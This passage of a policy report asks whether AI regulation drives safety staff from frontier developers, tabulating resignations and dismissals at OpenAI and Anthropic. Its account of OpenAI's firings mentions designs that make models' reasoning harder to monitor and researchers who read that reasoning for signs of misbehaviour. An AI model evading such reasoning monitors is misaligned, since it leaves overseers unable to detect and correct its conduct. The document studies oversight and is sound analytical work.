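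Such a loss would seem to support the critics if researchers counted only developers' employees. Its effect on safety would depend on what the staff did in their new jobs. An expert who moved from a developer to a regulator with access to unreleased models might prevent more harm than before, while one who spent her time checking registration forms would probably prevent less.

### What gives specialists influence

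The cases differ in who chose the specialists, whom they answered to and what they could stop.

| Specialists | Who chose them | Whom they answered to | What they could stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity staff at American companies | The company | Company managers | Varied by company | Modest gains for all three groups |
| German data protection officers | The company, under a legal duty | Top management, with legal protection | Mostly advisory | High standing |
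| Boeing's representatives | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Boeing managers | They could withhold approval | Some felt undue pressure, and some concerns never reached the FAA |
| The FAA's technical experts | The FAA | FAA managers | Managers could overrule them | Managers sided with Boeing in some disputes |

Legal power to block a product did not guarantee influence. Boeing's representatives had more formal power than most diversity staff, but using it could delay a valuable aircraft while Boeing was competing with Airbus. Diversity staff seldom did anything that could cost their employer as much. AI safety staff are more like Boeing's representatives, because a failed test can delay a release while a rival moves ahead.

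Who a specialist reports to seems to matter most when a decision is expensive. A specialist who reports to the manager responsible for the release date has to persuade the person who loses most from a delay. The chief safety officer in Representative Jayapal's charter proposal would report to the board, which would avoid this conflict. But the company would presumably still pay the officer's salary, and a board worried about competition could also pressure the officer.

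Illinois' law leaves these choices to developers, but its auditors will review them from 2028. The auditors could ask how often senior safety staff objected to a release, who overruled them and whether those who objected kept their jobs. If auditors only check that the safety posts exist, they could approve a company with the same weakness as Boeing.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would work for outside organisations, so they would be more independent than Boeing's representatives were. They would lose much of that independence if a developer could choose a more agreeable evaluator after a bad result, or if they hoped to work for the developer later.

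## Why safety staff have left AI developers

Safety staff who resigned from AI companies mostly blamed competition between developers or their company's attitude to safety, and several others lost their jobs in disputes over what they had told outsiders. If regulation were driving them out, more should have left after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and some should have complained about paperwork or legal caution. There is no public record of either. That record covers only people whose reasons became public, so it could miss others who left quietly.

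### OpenAI's losses in 2024

OpenAI lost many of its best-known safety staff before any American law on frontier AI took effect. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counts eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who left in the first five months of 2024. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI created to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people.

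Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that his team was struggling to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's total. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, and gave up his shares so that he could criticise it later.

A leadership dispute may also have contributed. In November 2023 the board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, and 95% of staff signed a letter demanding his return. Four of the eight, including Leike and Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed.

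OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024 and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. By then, only three of the ten main contributors to the team's December 2023 announcement of research grants still worked at the company. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August, and Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left in November, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

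Some of the critics wanted more outside scrutiny. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that they also asked for better protection for whistleblowers. This makes it unlikely that the threat of regulation pushed the former employees out.

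### Resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026, just over a month after SB 53 took effect. In his letter, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes at length, he warned that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at Anthropic, but gave no example. He planned to write and perhaps study poetry.

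Sharma's resignation was public by 16 February, when *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI had quit within a week. Anthropic published its revised Responsible Scaling Policy eight days later, so its publication cannot have prompted him to leave, although he may have known about the revision in advance.

The same month, the campaign group Demand Progress argued for more regulation in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she warned about a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The order of events alone does not prove that her warning led to her dismissal.

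OpenAI lost more senior people that summer. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left in July during a reorganisation that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the company was reorganising because it was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). Chen also said safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models.

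Joshua Achiam, who previously led teams working on safety and on OpenAI's mission, also left the company in July, after almost nine years. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) reports that he had been considering leaving for some time and thought he could work on AI safety from outside a frontier developer. OpenAI's ethics director left in August.

The best-known resignation of the year was that of Jacob Coxon, who was not on the safety staff. He worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. He resigned in early September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while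 Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race.

Coxon wanted stronger government action. In November he said that only political action would slow the companies down, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

Shaya Zarkesh, another former Anthropic employee who was not on the safety staff, also blamed competition. He had worked on training Claude to use computers and then led a team that ran internal research infrastructure. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that employees who trust Anthropic more than its rivals can easily justify compromises that keep it ahead, such as removing its promise to pause. He still gave the company a great deal of credit for delaying its next model and admitting outside evaluators.

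David Robinson's resignation is more informative about the effects of paperwork, because he would have been among the first to notice if legal duties were turning safety work into form-filling. In his three and a half years at OpenAI, he had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases.

Robinson instead objected to OpenAI's culture. In an essay quoted by thezvi, he wrote that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". He wanted developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had ever had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He had left by 3 October, when Matias (2026) drew attention to the essay.

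Robinson asked for more procedure than OpenAI had, although he doubted rules would achieve much without a change in attitudes. Achiam called the central criticism "substantial and correct". He thought practices suited to the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents.

In early December, OpenAI researcher Vie McCoy resigned, fearing that humanity could survive and prosper but permanently lose its freedom to machines. McCoy planned to work full-time on a project called Coevolution, according to *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026).

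### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on ways for people outside a single company to monitor or slow AI development. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits the company had allowed to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had helped with that investigation and worked with other developers on keeping models' reasoning visible. Wang had promoted "pacing" AI development so that safety work could catch up.

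The dispute began in September, when The Information published an article about new OpenAI designs that would make models' reasoning harder to monitor. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

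OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. It found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with an outside safety researcher, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, identifies the outside researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research.

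OpenAI said the fired researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in their public letter. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, including these researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said each of them had violated its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI later described a "pattern of misconduct" but published no details.

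The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

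Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email inbox. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

In their joint letter, the three denied being the source for The Information. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. They also said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

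The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and they say they never received a written explanation. The disappearing messages are weak evidence, because people use them both to hide leaks and to protect ordinary conversations. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spying, because a few weeks earlier police had arrested a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms.

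Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have found real breaches of its rules but punished the researchers more harshly because they had become inconvenient. Balesni seemed unsure of the motive. Part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation" by people who were paranoid and short of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

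The case may still produce better evidence. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. Constantin reports that they also cited a New York Times account of two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time.

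### Whether outside oversight costs developers staff

The dismissals suggest that the researchers most useful to an outside evaluator are also the most exposed to accusations of leaking. An evaluator needs help from employees who understand the models, and those employees also know secrets that rivals would pay a lot for. Critics of regulation rarely discuss this risk.

Disputes of this kind began before METR had access to OpenAI. In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reports that Aschenbrenner believes OpenAI was really punishing him for sending the board a memo about poor security. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI told him explicitly that it would not have fired him without the memo.

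Outside oversight probably makes such disputes more common, because it requires staff to talk to outsiders much more often. But no law required OpenAI to give METR or Redwood access, so the 2026 dismissals don't show how a legal duty affects disputes. Illinois' audits will start to provide that evidence in 2028, when staff at every large developer will have to talk to an outside auditor.

Clear rules could prevent some of the harm. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and systems. It told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model design. An Anthropic researcher who describes a failed safety test to METR therefore knows that the company approves. The fired researchers asked OpenAI for similar rules, so that employees would know what was allowed.

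SB 53's whistleblower protection might apply to concerns the three employees had raised with their managers, but probably not to their conversations with METR. A state could also protect what employees tell an approved evaluator.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from outside oversight. That had not happened by late October. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations and disclosed a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood had worked inside the company. But METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

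Employees' fear could weaken oversight even if nobody else leaves. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". A developer could then welcome an evaluator, pass its review and keep all its safety staff without the evaluator hearing about the most serious problems.

### The reasons people gave

The table covers 13 people who gave a reason for leaving or whose employer gave one. Several had more than one reason, so the choice of category is a judgement.

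| When they left | Who | Reason | Category | State law in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, Superalignment researchers at OpenAI | Dismissed over an alleged leak | Disclosure | None |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher at OpenAI | Lost confidence in the company's behaviour | Culture | None |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-leader of Superalignment at OpenAI | Products came before safety | Competition and speed | None |
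| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, safeguards research lead at Anthropic | Pressure to set values aside | Culture | SB 53 |
| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam, former safety team leader at OpenAI | Could work on safety elsewhere | Other | SB 53 |
| August 2026 | Shaya Zarkesh, infrastructure lead at Anthropic | Competition led to compromises | Competition and speed | SB 53 |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, pre-training researcher at Anthropic | The race to superintelligence | Competition and speed | SB 53 |
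| About 1 October 2026 | David Robinson, lead writer of safety reports at OpenAI | Weak safety culture | Culture | SB 53 |
| 1 October 2026 | Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers at OpenAI | Dismissed over sensitive information, which they dispute | Disclosure | SB 53 |
| December 2026 | Vie McCoy, researcher at OpenAI | Humanity could lose its freedom | Other | SB 53, with registration open in New York |

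Disputes over disclosure were the main reason for five of the 13 departures, competition for three and culture for three. Nobody blamed regulation. Changed or broken commitments were nobody's main reason, but they contributed to at least two departures. Leike complained about the promised computing power, and Zarkesh about Anthropic's promise to pause. Leike's case could be classified under culture instead of competition, but none of the 13 could reasonably be classified as a complaint about legal duties.

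Registration is an even less likely cause because New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, after everyone in the table except McCoy had left. Zarkesh published his letter on 26 November, but he had quit about three months earlier. Even if developers prepared early, a short administrative form would hardly have changed a researcher's job.

SB 53 is a more plausible cause, because its reporting duties were in force throughout 2026. Yet OpenAI lost at least ten prominent safety staff in 2024, when no such law was in force, and at least eight between January and early December 2026. The company grew considerably between those years, so the eight were probably a smaller share of its safety staff. These counts omit departures that attracted no attention, so they show only that there was no obvious surge.

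Anthropic's record seems to count slightly more against the law. The company had largely avoided public resignations over safety until 2026, when Sharma, Coxon and Zarkesh left. But two of the three were not safety staff, and both blamed the race between developers.

Regulation could still have contributed indirectly if SB 53 led a developer to weaken its promises and someone resigned over that without mentioning the law. Zarkesh's case is the closest to this, but he and Anthropic both attributed the loss of the pause promise to competitive pressure.

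### Why public resignations can mislead

People who publish a resignation letter are unusual. They have a grievance they think the public should hear, and they can usually risk annoying a former employer. Someone who left because she was tired of preparing quarterly summaries would have little reason to say so publicly, and reporters would have little reason to write about her. The absence of public complaints about paperwork is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that paperwork does not lead staff to leave.

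Most departures attract much less attention. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* reports that, around the time Sharma resigned, Anthropic also lost the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro and two technical employees, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur. All three seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI quietly after accusing it in an internal message of discouraging research on AI's negative effects. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* also warns that some public resignations are advertisements for the person leaving or for a new start-up.

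Money affects both which staff leave and which speak out. Kokotajlo had to give up shares to keep his freedom to criticise OpenAI, and others may have preferred to keep their shares. Coxon left Anthropic before all his shares there had vested, but he still held a stake in OpenAI, which he later promised to donate to AI safety organisations.

Share sales will also make future departures harder to interpret. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the same month New York opened its registration. If many employees leave in 2027, some may be leaving because they have become rich enough to stop working. A researcher who compared departures before and after registration could easily mistake the effect of share sales for the effect of the law.

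Many people with the same worries stay, including two who lead safety teams at Anthropic. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, supported some of Coxon's claims.

In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes Wang's guess that the 1,386 signatories of a July 2026 petition, who wanted the American government to slow AI development, made up about 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers. That implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees. The nine people in the table who left in 2026 would then be about one employee in 1,500 to 1,900, and the petition's signatories outnumbered them about 150 to one.

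Without total staff numbers, outsiders who rely on public letters could misjudge a law's effect on departures. Suppose a developer has 200 safety staff, 20 of whom leave each year, and two of those 20 explain themselves in public. If a new law doubled departures to 40, but the extra 20 left quietly, outsiders would still see two letters. If the law instead protected whistleblowers so well that four of the original 20 spoke out, outsiders would see twice as many letters even though departures hadn't increased. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, so the second mistake is a real possibility.

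### Team closures, transfers and missing headcounts

Developers rarely publish how many people work on safety, and the available information is mostly about reorganisations. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, changed leaders twice in less than a year without anyone resigning from the company. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to a job on AI reasoning. The company said he would still work on core AI safety, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

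His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by April 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI. A spokesperson told Obsolete that he had worked closely on the new safety framework and would probably still contribute to such work. OpenAI spread the team's tasks across several groups and put an internal safety committee in charge of governing them.

Both changes came before SB 53 became law. They show that a developer can lose safety leaders without losing employees. A researcher who resigns may also continue the same work at another developer, as Schulman did when he moved to Anthropic.

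A merged team is even harder to assess. When OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026, safety staff may have gained earlier access to decisions about new models. They may also have become more dependent on the people who wanted to finish those models, a problem Boeing's safety specialists also had. Outsiders can't tell which effect was larger from the number of safety staff alone.

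The largest known change in safety staffing was an increase. In November, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, far more people than all the departures in the table. Zarkesh, who had no obvious reason to flatter the company, confirms that a substantial number of capabilities researchers moved towards safety.

The transfers may add less than one would expect from the number of people moved. An engineer who improves security against hackers does useful work but doesn't replace someone who knows how to detect deception in a model. New safety researchers also need time to learn, and Anthropic could move people back when competition intensifies.

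Comparable yearly figures would give a much better test. A developer could report how many people research or test risks, how many prepare legal documents, how many in each group left, and how much time researchers spend on filings. If researchers at developers with heavier legal duties began leaving at higher rates while compliance teams grew, that would be evidence for the critics' view.

### Moves into government

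Safety staff could also leave because governments hire them, and several experts from AI developers have joined public institutes that test models. Jade Leung moved from OpenAI to the British government's AI safety body in 2023, and Geoffrey Irving joined it from Google DeepMind in 2024. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the American institute in 2024. These bodies don't license or register developers, so the moves reflect governments' demand for expertise more than any burden on the companies.

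New York's office has hired too few people to have much effect so far. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, became deputy director for the RAISE Act in September 2026. According to WRFA, the state planned to add more full-time staff over the following months, and employees of its financial regulator with experience in technology and cybersecurity were already helping. Their help lets the state start work without recruiting from developers' safety teams, but reviewing a framework's technical claims will probably require people who have tested frontier models.
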